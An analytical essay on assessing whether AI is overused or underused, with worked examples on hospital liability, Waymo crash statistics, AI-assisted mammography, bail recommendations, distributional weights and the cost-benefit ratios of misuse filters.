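Whether new tasks will arrive quickly enough is uncertain. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas cite David Autor and colleagues, who found that displacement has grown stronger over the last forty years and that new work has sometimes appeared too slowly to offset it. They also cite older evidence that displaced workers suffer large and lasting earnings losses. But they note that building data centres and energy infrastructure creates skilled jobs that may pay more than those AI removes.

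Some of the newest data can't settle this, because they show which existing tasks people have set up AI agents to do, but not which new tasks agents create. *Who Delegates to AI?* (2026) studies files of instructions for agents, each written for a particular task and published on the software-sharing site GitHub. It matches these files to a fixed list of tasks from O*NET, an American database of occupations, and a task that agents bring into being won't be on that list. The paper suggests using job postings and records of agents' work to keep the list up to date.

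## When is AI used too little, and why is that hard to see?

A list of the tasks people give to AI agents leaves out the tasks they could have delegated but didn't. Most other evidence about AI has the same gap, because people record what a system does and seldom record what happens when it isn't used. Yet underuse is just as wasteful as overuse. The hospital in the worked example used its tool too little when it ignored a benefit to outsiders, and its accounts would not have shown this.

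Pagallo, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2023), in *The underuse of AI in the health sector*, argue that health systems forgo large benefits, an *opportunity cost*, when they leave useful AI in the laboratory. They follow *AI4People* in defining underuse as what happens when AI goes unused for the wrong reasons. But a hospital can also use too little AI for reasons that make sense for the hospital itself.

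### Benefits and harms that the operator doesn't share equally

An operator uses AI too little when some of the benefit goes to other people and isn't counted in its metric. By June 2026, Waymo's taxis had driven 271 million miles without a human driver. The company estimates that they had 87 fewer crashes that injured a pedestrian than average human drivers would have had over the same distance. Passengers pay Waymo for rides, but nobody pays it for preventing these injuries. If Waymo sets its fleet size by fares alone, it will tend to run too few cars, unless the cars also impose costs it ignores, such as extra traffic. Pinter's device firms similarly install too little AI because part of the gain appears in another sector.

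Liability can widen the gap. Courts usually make people pay for harm they cause, and much less often for harm they could have prevented with a tool that nobody required them to use. Suppose a hospital could use a diagnostic tool on 10,000 patients a year. The tool would prevent 20 serious injuries and cause 5 new ones. Each injury does $100,000 of harm, and the tool costs $300,000.

| | Hospital | Everyone |
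|---|---|---|
| 20 injuries prevented | $0 | +$2,000,000 |
| 5 injuries caused | −$500,000 | −$500,000 |
| Cost of the tool | −$300,000 | −$300,000 |
| Total | −$800,000 | +$1,200,000 |

The hospital turns the tool down. Exempting it from liability would not change that decision, because it would still lose $300,000 and would no longer have a financial reason to reduce the 5 injuries to 2. The hospital would decide differently if patients could also sue over the 20 injuries, which could happen if courts came to regard the tool as part of ordinary care.

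### When protection from unequal accuracy reduces access

A liability rule can also change which patients benefit from AI. A US federal rule forbids health-care providers from discriminating through clinical decision tools and requires them to make reasonable efforts to find and reduce such discrimination. *Algorithm Design and Physician Liability* (Luan, Singh and Dai, 2026) models a simplified version, in which a doctor is liable if an algorithm is less accurate for a disadvantaged group and the doctor gives someone in that group the wrong treatment by following it.

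In the model, the doctor chooses between two treatments, one of which is right. Let q be the doctor's confidence in the likelier one, which can be anything from 50 to 100 per cent. Following an AI with accuracy ρ changes the chance of the right treatment from q to ρ. The right treatment is worth b, using the AI costs the patient c, and a wrong treatment brings liability of ℓ. If the doctor weighs liability as heavily as the patient's benefit, and earns no fee for using AI, the doctor consults it for a disadvantaged patient when

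b(ρ − q) > c + (1 − ρ)ℓ.

The last term is the expected liability. It disappears once the AI is equally accurate for both groups.

In this invented example, b = 100, c = 5, and accuracy is 90 per cent for advantaged patients and 85 per cent for disadvantaged ones. The table gives the share of each group for whom the doctor uses the AI.

| Liability per wrong treatment | Developer's response | Disadvantaged patients | Advantaged patients |
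|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 60% | 70% |
| 100 | None | 30% | 70% |
| 200 | None yet | 0% | 70% |
| 200 | Sets accuracy at 87% for both groups | 64% | 64% |

A liability of 100 halves the use of AI for the patients the rule is meant to protect. The AI would still help the patients who lose access, even though it is less accurate for them. At 200, the doctor stops using it for them. The developer earns a fee per use, so it then has a strong reason to fix the disparity, and access returns. In the full model, the developer also shifts effort towards the disadvantaged group before it reaches equal accuracy, so access can start to recover earlier.

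Luan and colleagues find that a regulator who tries to avoid the dip by requiring equal accuracy can harm both groups. Data on disadvantaged patients are scarcer and accuracy for them costs more to improve, so the developer may comply mainly by letting accuracy fall for everyone else. Doctors who earn a fee for using AI may then use it where it doesn't help. The model leaves out malpractice law, and it doesn't show whether liability in a real hospital is on the falling or the rising part of the curve.

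### Investments that pay only if others make them

Some AI is worth little until somebody else invests too. In the English studies of chest X-rays, faster reading sped up diagnosis only when a quick CT scan followed. A radiology department may not be able to pay for quicker scans alone, and there's little point in holding CT slots open unless X-rays are read sooner. Pagallo and colleagues describe a similar obstacle for software that supports doctors' decisions. The software needs patient data, but record systems often can't exchange it.

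*The Reverse Big Push* (Banerjee and Wang, 2026) applies this reasoning to a region whose law practices, design studios and accounting offices all have access to the best AI. Each firm must decide whether to keep a team of specialists working with the AI or let the AI replace much of the team. The region can end up with too much automation and too little AI that works alongside people. The title refers to the "big push" theory of industrialisation, in which factories that would be unprofitable alone are worth building together because their workers buy one another's products.

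Let M be a firm's sales, W the payroll of a full team, and d the share of the team that automation replaces. Let b be the share of each sales dollar that remains after paying for AI. Profits are

- b₁M − W with a full team, and
- b₂M − (1 − d)W after automating.

Banerjee and Wang assume that b₁ is larger than b₂, because teams raise the quality of the work by more than they raise its AI costs. A firm gains from keeping the team when (b₁ − b₂)M > dW. The left side grows with sales and the right side is a fixed saving, so a team is worth its salary only when sales are high enough. Sales depend partly on how many other firms are still paying salaries.

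Suppose b₁ is 0.9, b₂ is 0.7, a full payroll is $25 and automation removes 80 per cent of it. Workers spend half their wages on local services, outside clients spend $92.50 per firm, and the firms' owners live elsewhere.

| What the other firms do | Sales per firm | Profit with a team | Profit after automating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep their teams | $105 | $69.50 | $68.50 |
| Automate | $95 | $60.50 | $61.50 |

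Each firm does best by copying the others. If all of them automate, each earns $61.50 instead of $69.50, and a firm that rebuilt its team alone would lose another dollar. Temporary support could be enough to keep people in work, because firms would want to keep their teams once most had rebuilt them. In Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's model, by contrast, a firm gains by automating regardless of what its rivals do, so keeping people in work requires a permanent policy.

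More flexible wages narrow the range of conditions in which a region can get stuck, but don't eliminate that range if enough people are willing to work for slightly higher pay. The welfare comparison is a weaker part of the model because it counts the gains of workers and firms' owners but leaves out the AI supplier. A total for everyone would include the supplier's profit on the fees that leave the region. The model also provides no evidence that any region is in this trap. A slump with layoffs would look the same if AI were just better at the work.

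### Who keeps a record of a crash that didn't happen?

In *The Good, the Bad, and the Invisible with Its Opportunity Costs*, Pagallo and Durante (2022) call underuse "invisible" and attribute this to the novelty of the subject, the difficulty of measuring it, and neglect. A more basic reason is that accident reports mention AI when it caused the harm, but not when it would have prevented it. When AI does prevent an accident, there is no victim and no report.

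eWeek's *Waymo’s Driverless Cars Cut Serious Crashes by 91%, New Data Shows* describes how a passenger posted on Reddit that their Waymo had just run over a dog. Waymo confirmed that the car had hit a small unleashed dog. The deaths of animals led to protests, and a member of San Francisco's governing board urged California to let residents vote on whether driverless cars could operate in their communities. The 87 pedestrians can't campaign on the other side, because nobody knows who they are.

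Official records add a second bias, because companies report their cars' mishaps much more fully than people report their own. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation funded by insurers, explains this in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Until 2025, a self-driving car that scraped its underside while turning into a parking lot counted as a crash. Human drivers don't report about half of all crashes and a third of crashes with injuries. The researchers examined 736 crashes on public roads from 2021 to 2024 with the automation engaged, and judged that a reasonable person would have reported only 22 per cent of them to the police. Comparing the raw count with police statistics would therefore make the cars look more than four times as bad as they were.

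Incident counts also need to be adjusted for how much the AI is used. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) found that the number of reported incidents was roughly flat over time, while the number per million autonomous miles drifted down, though neither trend was statistically distinguishable from no change. The average of 1.67 incidents per million miles is not directly comparable to the human rate of 2.1 police-reported crashes per million miles, because the incidents include near misses and software faults, and the autonomous miles come only from California.

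The bias can also make AI look better than it is. In the Medicare pilot, for example, the savings from refusals are easier to count than the harm to patients who go without care. An applicant whom a résumé filter wrongly rejects will probably never find out. So an assessor has to check, for each system, whose losses are recorded.

Distrust based on a lopsided record can lead doctors and patients to underuse AI, but they may also have good reasons for using it less. Pagallo and colleagues list fear of replacement, worries about legal consequences and unease about systems whose results can't be explained. They also mention a decision-support tool that raised so many alerts that its use could fall sharply. After a team tracked how often the alerts fired and changed the tool in response to users' complaints, adoption went up. Those doctors were ignoring a badly designed tool, so pushing them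 to obey it would have been a mistake.

### Putting a price on AI that nobody uses

Pagallo and colleagues define the opportunity cost of underuse as the gain in productivity and quality that a health system would get from enough AI, minus the cost of buying and maintaining it. They cite an estimate of 1 to 2 per cent of GDP for Italy, from Pagallo's earlier book. Italy spends around 9 per cent of GDP on public health care, so the estimate equals 11 to 22 per cent of that budget. It also includes costs outside the budget, such as patients' wasted journeys, traffic congestion and pollution.

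That number deserves little weight. Pagallo and Durante write that the problem is "not 'whether' but 'how much'", which takes for granted the "whether" that an assessor most needs to test. A study that used the English X-ray tool's accuracy scores to estimate the loss from not using it would have recorded a loss at every hospital without the tool, even though the trial detected no benefit.

Their proposals are more useful than their estimate. They want researchers to measure opportunity costs separately for each class of AI system and each country, and they point to existing measures such as quality-adjusted life years, which combine length of life with health. They also want governments to start with the most important cases of underuse, tackle them with projects that can grow, and grade participating bodies on a scale instead of as compliant or not. Measuring each class of system separately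 is the most important proposal, because two tools that read medical images can have opposite results.

### Driverless cars

The latest peer-reviewed comparison of driverless taxis with human drivers is *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano and colleagues, 2025). It covers Waymo's first 56.7 million miles with no human behind the wheel, up to January 2025. It compares Waymo's crashes, taken from federal reports, with police-reported crashes of human drivers, matched by location, road type and vehicle type. Waymo had significantly lower rates of crashes with any injury, with an airbag deployment and with a serious injury. Its rate of injury crashes between vehicles at intersections was 96 per cent lower. Its crash rate was not significantly higher for any of the 11 crash types.

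Waymo has since applied the same approach to its 271 million miles.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 |
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 |

The "any injury" benchmark includes an upward adjustment for crashes that people never report. Without it, the reduction would still be about three-quarters. Serious crashes are rare, so the first row rests on about 3 crashes, against a benchmark of 58. At the American average of a little over one death per 100 million miles, human drivers would have had only about three fatal crashes over this distance, too few for a firm comparison.

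All of these figures come from Waymo or its researchers, but outsiders have checked them. In *Rise of the machines*, the study behind the IIHS announcement, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read each crash narrative and kept the crashes that a reasonable person would report. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's rate of these crashes was 68 per cent lower than that of human drivers in the same areas and years. It was 76 per cent lower in Phoenix and 71 per cent lower in Los Angeles, but only 35 per cent lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4 per cent higher, based on a small sample. According to Streetsblog USA's *report waymo surpasses the way too low human driver safety bar* (2026), the San Francisco figure may reflect inconsistencies in which crashes count as police-reportable.

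The mileage figures come from Waymo, which publishes them voluntarily. No other company does, so IIHS could not calculate crash rates for the others. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) instead compares the mix of crash types across all companies, which doesn't require mileage but can't show whether crashes are more or less frequent. The evidence is therefore strong for Waymo's cars in a few cities, but very limited for other companies' cars.

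In 2017, Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, tried to estimate how many people would die if driverless cars were held back until they were safer. *The Enemy of Good* compared allowing the cars once they were 10 per cent safer than the average human driver with waiting until they were 75 or 90 per cent safer. In some of their scenarios, waiting led to more than half a million additional American deaths over several decades, because the technology had less time to spread and improve.

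Events have not followed either path closely. At 7.1 million miles, Waymo's rate of injury crashes was already 80 per cent below the human benchmark, so the company hardly faced a choice between a mediocre driverless car now and a good one later. Its cars also spread slowly. In the IIHS study, Waymo drove about 50 million miles while people in the same places drove 222 billion, over 4,000 times as many. The forecast of half a million lives depended on mass adoption, and it would be wrong to quote it as the toll of regulatory delay. The cost of the cars and the work of entering new cities may have held Waymo back more than any safety threshold.

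### Breast screening

In medical imaging, AI can be tested in randomised trials, which provide better evidence than benchmarks. In 2021 and 2022, the MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) assigned about 106,000 Swedish women to one of two ways of reading their mammograms. In the control group, two radiologists read each examination, as is usual in much of Europe. In the other group, AI software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. Veronica Hernström and colleagues published the detection results in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2025, and Jessie Gommers and colleagues published the two-year follow-up in *The Lancet* in January 2026.

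| Measure | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

The number of readings fell by 44 per cent. This is the measure that matters most directly to a clinic short of radiologists, but on its own the fall could mean less careful screening. The detection rate rose by 29 per cent, while false alarms stayed at just under 1.5 per cent in both groups. A higher detection rate can overstate the benefit to patients, because it includes cancers that grow so slowly that they would never have caused trouble, and finding those leads to needless treatment.

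*Interval cancers*, which are found between a clear screening and the next one, are a better guide because they include dangerous cancers that the screening missed. The AI group had 12 per cent fewer, though the confidence interval ran from 35 per cent fewer to 18 per cent more. The trial met its goal of showing that AI support was not appreciably worse on this measure, but it did not establish that AI support was better.

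The measures should stay separate because they changed by very different amounts. Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers, so most of the additional cancers would not have surfaced within two years. Earlier treatment may help many of those women, and some of the rest may have had an operation they didn't need. The trial hasn't yet shown how many women are in each group, or whether screening with AI reduces deaths.

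Even so, the case for underuse is much stronger here than it was for the X-ray tool. A programme that pays two radiologists to read every mammogram could get results at least about as good with little more than half the readings. The saving would not carry over to the United States, where one radiologist usually reads each mammogram. MASAI tested only one product in one part of Sweden, so a clinic elsewhere would want to check the software on its own patients.

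### Conjectured benefits

Chatham House, a British policy institute, objects that governments' AI strategies tend to give uncertain benefits the same weight as harms that have already occurred. One strategy balances the potential of risk-scoring software to make bail and sentencing more consistent against its implications for human rights. Chatham House says there is ample proof of the harm but uneven evidence of the benefit. It adds that the two often fall on different people, as when a fraud detector saves an agency money but leads to a false accusation against a claimant. It recommends that policymakers weigh AI's failures more heavily than its successes, and study any use further if there is evidence that it would increase the risks to some groups.

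The objection holds against Pagallo's estimate for Italy, and against anyone who treats a promising laboratory result as a lost benefit. A 30 per cent chance of a $100 benefit should count as $30, which doesn't outweigh a certain harm of $40. But the proposed remedy goes too far. The hospital's tool would cause 5 injuries and prevent 20, yet a rule that gives extra weight to AI's failures could keep it out of use. People harmed by the lack of a tool are hurt just as badly as those harmed by its use. Chatham House gives the example of driverless cars, which it describes as still prone to failure in unfamiliar conditions and not yet deployed at scale. That description is out of date where Waymo operates.

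To show that a technology is underused, a study has to compare it with what people do now, per mile or per patient, on an outcome that matters to them. It also has to cover the uses that would be added, which may differ from those already tested. Applying Waymo's 68 per cent reduction to all 222 billion miles that people drove in the IIHS study would give about 600,000 fewer crash involvements, but many of those miles were on freeways and in suburbs where Waymo had little or no driverless record. A ride that replaces a bus journey may not make anyone safer, and an assessor would still have to subtract the cost of the cars and any extra congestion. The safety benefit is well established for more rides of the kind Waymo already provides in Phoenix, but the other costs and benefits of those rides are not.

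The question is closer to being settled for breast screening. A programme like Sweden's is very probably using too little AI if it still has two people read every image and meets three conditions: it has a backlog of unread mammograms, it has checked the software on its own patients, and it pays less for the software than the radiologists' time saved is worth.

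## How can an assessor tell overuse from underuse?

Breast screening is unusually easy to assess because a large trial compared AI with the readers it would replace. Most assessors have to start from what an organisation already records, usually how often people use the system, how accurate it is and how much good it does on average. All three can look good even when the organisation uses AI too much for one task and too little for another.

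### One system, overused and underused

Suppose a council provides home help for older people. A package of help costs taxpayers $400. It is worth $600 to an applicant who needs it and $200 to one who doesn't, so a mistaken refusal and a mistaken grant each lose society $200. Each month the council sends 2,000 applications to an AI system and 500 to its officials. The AI costs as much per case as the officials do.

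| Type of application | Cases | Decided by | Officials' accuracy | AI's accuracy | Value of using AI, per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complex needs | 1,000 | AI | 70% | 90% | +$40 |
| Leaving hospital | 500 | AI | 85% | 90% | +$10 |
| Renewals | 500 | AI | 97.5% | 90% | −$15 |
| Extra hours | 500 | Officials | 87.5% | 90% | +$5 |

The value in the last column is the difference in accuracy multiplied by $200. The council loses $7,500 a month by using the AI for renewals, where officials who know the applicants are more accurate, and forgoes $2,500 a month by not using it for requests for extra hours. The system still looks like a success because the average value across the 2,000 cases that go to the AI is $18.75. Giving renewals to officials and requests for extra hours to the AI would raise the monthly gain from $37,500 to $47,500.

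The adoption rate would be 80 per cent before and after the swap. Accuracy would not change either, because the AI is right 90 per cent of the time in every group. The average benefit would rise to $23.75, but it is an unreliable guide. If the council first stopped using AI for renewals, the average would rise to $30, and adding the requests for extra hours would then lower it. A manager who wanted a high average would refuse the second step, even though it adds $2,500 a month.

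Real gains are often this uneven. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) cites a field study of 5,172 customer-support workers whose productivity rose by 15 per cent on average with an AI assistant. Most of the gain went to less experienced workers, and the most experienced sometimes did worse work. According to the review, planning around averages leads organisations to invest too much where the gains are small and too little where they are large.

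Group averages also hide variation within each group. *Welfare at Risk* (2025) shows that they understate the losses of the people a policy hurts most. By group averages, the worst-affected quarter of the council's AI cases are the renewals, which lose $15 each. Some cases in other groups probably lose more than that, so the true worst quarter loses at least $15 each on average.

An assessor therefore has to estimate the value of the particular cases that a change would add or remove. A reasonable procedure is:

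1. Name everyone the system affects.
2. Choose outcomes on which nobody has optimised the system.
3. Establish what would happen without the AI.
4. Vary the amount of use, preferably at random, and measure what changes.
5. Report the result for each group, with its uncertainty.

### People and outcomes

The council's list would include applicants, the relatives who look after them, taxpayers, people on the waiting list and the officials. The UK government's *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions* (2024) suggests finding less obvious effects with a "pre-mortem", a meeting in which participants assume that the project has failed and propose reasons. Choosing whom to list is partly a moral decision. Kasy asks whether to count only citizens or residents, or also foreigners, future generations and animals.

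The assessor should use outcomes that played no part in building or choosing the system. If the council trained its AI to imitate past decisions and picked the fastest version, agreement with past decisions and speed are poor evidence of benefit. Better evidence would come from independent assessors who visit a random sample of applicants without knowing who decided their cases, and from records of falls and hospital admissions.

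An outcome stops being independent if engineers see the assessors' findings every month and keep whichever version does best on them, because the findings then become a selection metric. The council could avoid this by keeping one outcome from the development team. It should also write down its chosen outcomes in advance, so that nobody can pick the most flattering one later. In its updated general evaluation guidance, the UK government (2026) now expects this kind of preregistration where it is proportionate.

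### Compared with what?

The alternative to AI is often a person who also makes mistakes. *Man and machine* (Dyevre, 2026), a review of AI in criminal courts, separates three questions that people tend to confuse: how well a tool predicts, whether it predicts better than a judge, and whether judges decide better when they have it. The third matters most if a judge will still make the decision, because a judge can ignore an accurate tool or follow it in the wrong cases.

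*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) tested the third question in Dane County, Wisconsin, where judges decide whether to release an arrested person on a promise to return or to demand cash bail. In randomly selected cases, the judge also saw a recommendation based on a formula that scores the person's age and criminal history.

Nobody can count the judges' mistakes directly, because nobody can observe how people who had to post bail would have behaved without that condition. Ben-Michael and colleagues show that randomisation gets round this. Suppose each group has 1,000 people, of whom the same unknown number, G, would cause no trouble if released without bail. The other numbers here are invented.

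| | Judge alone | Judge with recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Released, no trouble | 600 | 580 |
| Released, trouble | 150 | 120 |
| Needless demands for bail | G − 600 | G − 580 |
| All mistakes | G − 450 | G − 460 |

The recommendation prevents 10 mistakes whatever G is, because G cancels out. An assessor can therefore know the difference between two systems without knowing how good either is. Whether the recommendation helps still depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. If a needless demand for bail is twice as bad as a mistaken release, the totals become 2G − 1,050 and 2G − 1,040, and the recommendation does harm.

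In the real trial, judges departed from the formula's recommendation in slightly more than 30 per cent of cases. Seeing the recommendation made them agree with it about 5.6 percentage points more often but did not detectably improve their decisions. The trial had no group in which the formula decided alone, but its data were enough to calculate upper and lower limits on how the formula would have done. It would have done worse than the judges at predicting missed court dates and new violent crime, mainly because it would have demanded bail from too many people who would have caused no trouble. A large language model also did worse than the judges. Today's models might not do worse, and the same method could test them on the same cases.

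The council should record how well its officials decide before it brings in the AI, as the UK government recommends. After a few years of handing over the work, the officials may be out of practice, as Battu's model of lost skills predicts, and a comparison made then would overstate how much the AI improves decisions.

### Trying more use and less use

Experiments are easier with software than with most public services, because an organisation can control who gets access and when. The council could test for underuse by sending a random half of the requests for extra hours to the AI, and for overuse by returning a random half of the renewals to officials. If one decision affects another, for example through a shared waiting list, the council could randomise whole offices instead, or make the change one office at a time in random order.

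Some study designs measure marginal value almost automatically. The UK government suggests giving everyone access to a tool and randomly encouraging some of them to use it. Suppose encouragement raises the share of cases in which staff use the AI from 60 to 70 per cent, and the average value per case rises by 50 cents. If encouragement affects value only by increasing use, the extra uses are worth an average of 0.50/0.10 = $5 each. This figure doesn't measure the value of AI use in the 60 per cent of cases where staff would have used it anyway.

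A cut-off works similarly. If the council sends cases to the AI only when they score below 50 for complexity, comparing cases that score 49 with those that score 51 shows whether the council should move the cut-off a little, but not whether the AI would cope with a case that scores 90.

After a roll-out, an assessor can compare changes over time in places with and without the AI. It also helps to check something the AI should not have affected, as the WISeR study did with treatments that Medicare had planned to include but never did.

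The groups nearest the margin are the hardest to measure. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the AI's advantage on complex needs, a trial would need about 60 cases decided by officials and 60 by the AI. Detecting its disadvantage on renewals would take about 160 of each. For extra hours, where the difference is only 2.5 percentage points, it would take about 2,500 of each, or ten months of applications. A smaller trial would probably find "no significant difference" there, which a council could easily misread as evidence that the AI has no value. The assessor should report the range of differences that fits the data and the version of the AI tested, since the next version may behave differently.

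### Whose dollars count for more?

So far every dollar has counted equally. In the first two groups, all the mistakes are refusals of people who need help, and in the last two they are grants to people who don't. The kind of mistake determines who gains and who loses when the AI takes over these decisions.

| Type of application | Applicant | Taxpayers | Equal weights | Applicant's dollar counts three times |
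|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complex needs | +$120 | −$80 | +40 | +280 |
| Leaving hospital | +$30 | −$20 | +10 | +70 |
| Renewals | +$15 | −$30 | −15 | +15 |
| Extra hours | −$5 | +$10 | +5 | −5 |

Both verdicts reverse when the weight on applicants rises above 2. At a weight of 3, the AI's lax decisions on renewals are worthwhile and its strictness about extra hours is harmful. A weight of 3 is plausible, since it follows if taxpayers earn three times as much as applicants and the value of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to income.

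In November 2023, the US government revised Circular A-4, its guide to cost–benefit analysis, to allow weights of this kind, as *Improving Distributional Analysis in Regulatory Evaluation* (2025) describes. The White House budget office withdrew that revision in February 2025 and reinstated the 2003 version, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*.

*Benefit–Cost Analysis and Distributional Weights* considers two objections to weighting. The first is that people want different things, so it is hard to compare what a dollar is worth to each of them. The second is that governments should choose the most efficient policy and help poorer people through taxes and benefits. The renewals illustrate the second objection. The mistaken grants spend $400 on help that the recipient values at $200, when the recipient would rather have the $400. But this supports equal weights only if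 somebody sends the recipient the money, and a council choosing software usually has no power over the tax system.

Kasy thinks that because nearly every AI system creates winners and losers, anyone judging a system for society as a whole must explicitly weigh some people's gains against other people's losses. He thinks only democratic control of the systems' objectives, data and computing power can settle disputes over how to weigh them.

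Kasy also suggests running the calculation backwards to find the weights that would justify what an institution already does. The council's arrangement, with AI for renewals and officials for extra hours, is right only if a dollar to an applicant is worth at least two dollars to a taxpayer. The council may believe that, or it may never have looked at the numbers. Kasy interprets these implied weights as a measure of whose interests the powerful serve, which seems too quick because ignorance would produce the same pattern.

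The call for democratic control is the most contestable part of Kasy's argument, because voting may not produce a consistent answer. Korinek and Balwit recall a problem that the Marquis de Condorcet described in 1785. If one councillor ranks three policies A, B, C, another B, C, A, and a third C, A, B, then the council prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, each by two votes to one, so it has no first choice. In 1950 Kenneth Arrow proved that, under a few plausible conditions, no method of combining individual rankings reliably avoids such inconsistency unless one person dictates the result.

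Korinek and Balwit respond by settling for a *partial ordering*, which ranks only the choices on which people broadly agree. In the council's case, using AI for complex needs and for people leaving hospital is beneficial at any weight above two-thirds, so people who disagree strongly about inequality can agree on 1,500 of the 2,500 cases. For the rest, they may agree to let the council decide, or they may need a political process. Korinek and Balwit expect agreement to shrink as the group grows, so fewer questions will be settled for a global chatbot than for a local council.

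### Weights that nobody chose

Unlike a council, which can debate its weights, developers who train a language model on human preferences usually set weights without discussing them, by pooling feedback from many labellers. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) works out what those weights are. It proves that the trained model has the same effect on everyone's expected welfare as drawing one labeller at random for each question and giving the answer that person would choose. The proof assumes that people's preferences are a weighted sum of fixed features of the answers, and that the questions in training resemble those in use.

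Suppose a chatbot can answer medical questions frankly or cautiously. Of 100 people, 80 prefer frankness and gain 1 unit each from it, while the other 20 find it distressing and lose 10 each. Frankness produces a net loss of 120 units, so caution is better. But if the labellers are a representative sample and always choose what they prefer, the model will be frank 80 per cent of the time. If the developer recruits labellers only from the majority, the model will always be frank. Recruitment therefore affects how much each group's preferences count, but even a representative sample's choices don't show how much is at stake for each person.

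Wojtowicz and colleagues propose an alternative in which the developer maximises total welfare on the condition that nobody falls below a chosen floor. This is mathematically the same as putting extra weight on the people who would otherwise fall below it. They tested it on the preferences of 2,387 people who had compared chatbot answers. Pooling feedback and simply maximising total welfare each left some people worse off than if the model had picked answers at random. A floor limits those losses, but someone has to decide where to set it, and it lowers average welfare, mostly because satisfying a few people's preferences makes everyone else worse off.

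### What rights-based views reject

Some people reject the calculation itself, whatever the weights. If an applicant has a right to a human decision, or a right not to be treated differently because of race, a gain of $40 a case to others does not justify violating it. Korinek and Balwit accept that the usual welfare calculations can miss such duties. They see rights as a practical form of partial ordering, because people who disagree about most things can still agree on certain entitlements and leave other choices open. One example is the right under European data-protection law to see the information an organisation holds about oneself.

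A welfare floor cannot replace a right, because an applicant might receive more help than before and still be wronged by a decision that no one can explain. The assessor should therefore list the rights at stake first, discard any option that violates them, and use the sum to rank the remaining options.

That compromise would not satisfy libertarians, whose position Kasy says his framework excludes. In their view, an outcome is just if it results from property, contracts and voluntary exchange, even if it leaves people poor or unequal. On this view, a feed that wastes willing users' time would not be overused in any sense that concerns the state. No experiment can resolve this disagreement with the efficiency standard. The libertarian objection is weaker when AI harms people who never agreed to its use, such as a pedestrian or a patient whose insurer refuses treatment.

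### Weighing misuse prevented against use lost

The same accounting applies to restrictions on AI, which nearly always block some good uses along with the bad. Anderljung and Hazell (2023), in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, propose multiplying two ratios. The *value ratio* compares the total harm from misuse with the total value of legitimate use:

(misuses / uses) × (harm per misuse / value per use).

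The *targetedness ratio* compares how hard the restriction hits each:

(share of misuses caught / share of uses caught) × (effect on a caught misuse / effect on a caught use).

The product is the harm prevented divided by the value lost. If the product exceeds 1, the restriction does more good than harm, before counting the cost of running it.

Suppose people send a writing tool a million legitimate requests a month, worth $1 each, and 1,000 fraudulent ones that do $200 of harm each. The value ratio is 0.001 × 200 = 0.2. The table compares three filters that block every request they flag.

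| Filter | Misuses caught | Uses caught | Harm prevented | Value lost | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 26% | 9% | $52,000 | $90,000 | 0.58 |
| Good | 90% | 1% | $180,000 | $10,000 | 18 |
| Good, on a stricter setting | 95% | 6% | $190,000 | $60,000 | 3.2 |

The weak filter's rates come from an early OpenAI detector for AI-written text, which Anderljung and Hazell thought might not be targeted enough. The filter does more harm than good here, but it could still be useful with a milder response. If it sent flagged requests to a quick review that stopped the frauds, and legitimate users lost only a tenth of the value, the ratio would rise to 5.8.

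The stricter setting is a mistake even though its ratio is well above 1, because moving to it from the ordinary setting prevents another $10,000 of harm but loses another $50,000 of value. The ratio for the whole filter is an average, and is misleading in the same way as the council's average benefit of $18.75. An assessor should calculate the ratio for each tightening separately.

The ratio also depends on inputs that, for rare disasters, are little more than guesses. In 2021 two researchers reversed the toxicity penalty in a drug-discovery program, and within hours it listed more than 40,000 molecules it predicted to be toxic. Nobody knows how often someone would try this with bad intent, or how many people would die. Anderljung and Hazell argue that when the possible harm is this large, it is worth spending more to design a well-targeted restriction, even if the legitimate uses are more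 valuable overall.

### When nobody can measure social value precisely

That uncertainty is an extreme case of a general problem. The council cannot really know that home help is worth $600 to one person and $200 to another, and most social effects of AI are harder to price than home help. If every number in the calculation is doubtful, the result may seem no better than a guess.

But a decision often needs much less than a precise number. In *Partial Identification, Distributional Preferences, and the Welfare Ranking of Policies* (2016), Kasy works out which policies can be ranked using only upper and lower limits on their effects. His example is an American experiment that randomly assigned children to small or large classes. Many children switched classes, so the data give only a range for the effect of class size. Kasy could not rank the alternatives from the random assignment alone.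 When he also assumed, among other things, that smaller classes do not lower scores, he found that smaller classes for everyone would be an improvement whether the aim was to help weak students or strong ones. Moving teachers towards poorer children would clearly raise the lowest scores, but its effect on the highest scores was ambiguous.

Suppose the council's trials show only that using AI is worth between −$25 and −$5 for a renewal, and between −$2 and +$12 for a request for extra hours. The council should stop using AI for renewals, since every value in that range is negative. It can't yet tell whether AI does more good than harm for extra hours. But if it has already paid for 2,000 AI decisions a month and must choose between its present arrangement and the swap, it can confidently choose the swap, because each pair of cases exchanged gains at least 5 − 2 = $3.

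The council can still choose a policy when the range includes zero. *Producing Policy Recommendations* (2026) reviews rules for such cases, including *minimax regret*, which minimises the most a decision-maker could lose by choosing wrongly. Using AI for every request for extra hours risks losing $2 a case, and using it for none risks forgoing $12. Sending a random six-sevenths of the requests to the AI cuts the largest possible regret to about $1.71 a case. Officials would handle the rest, and comparing the two groups would gradually narrow the range.

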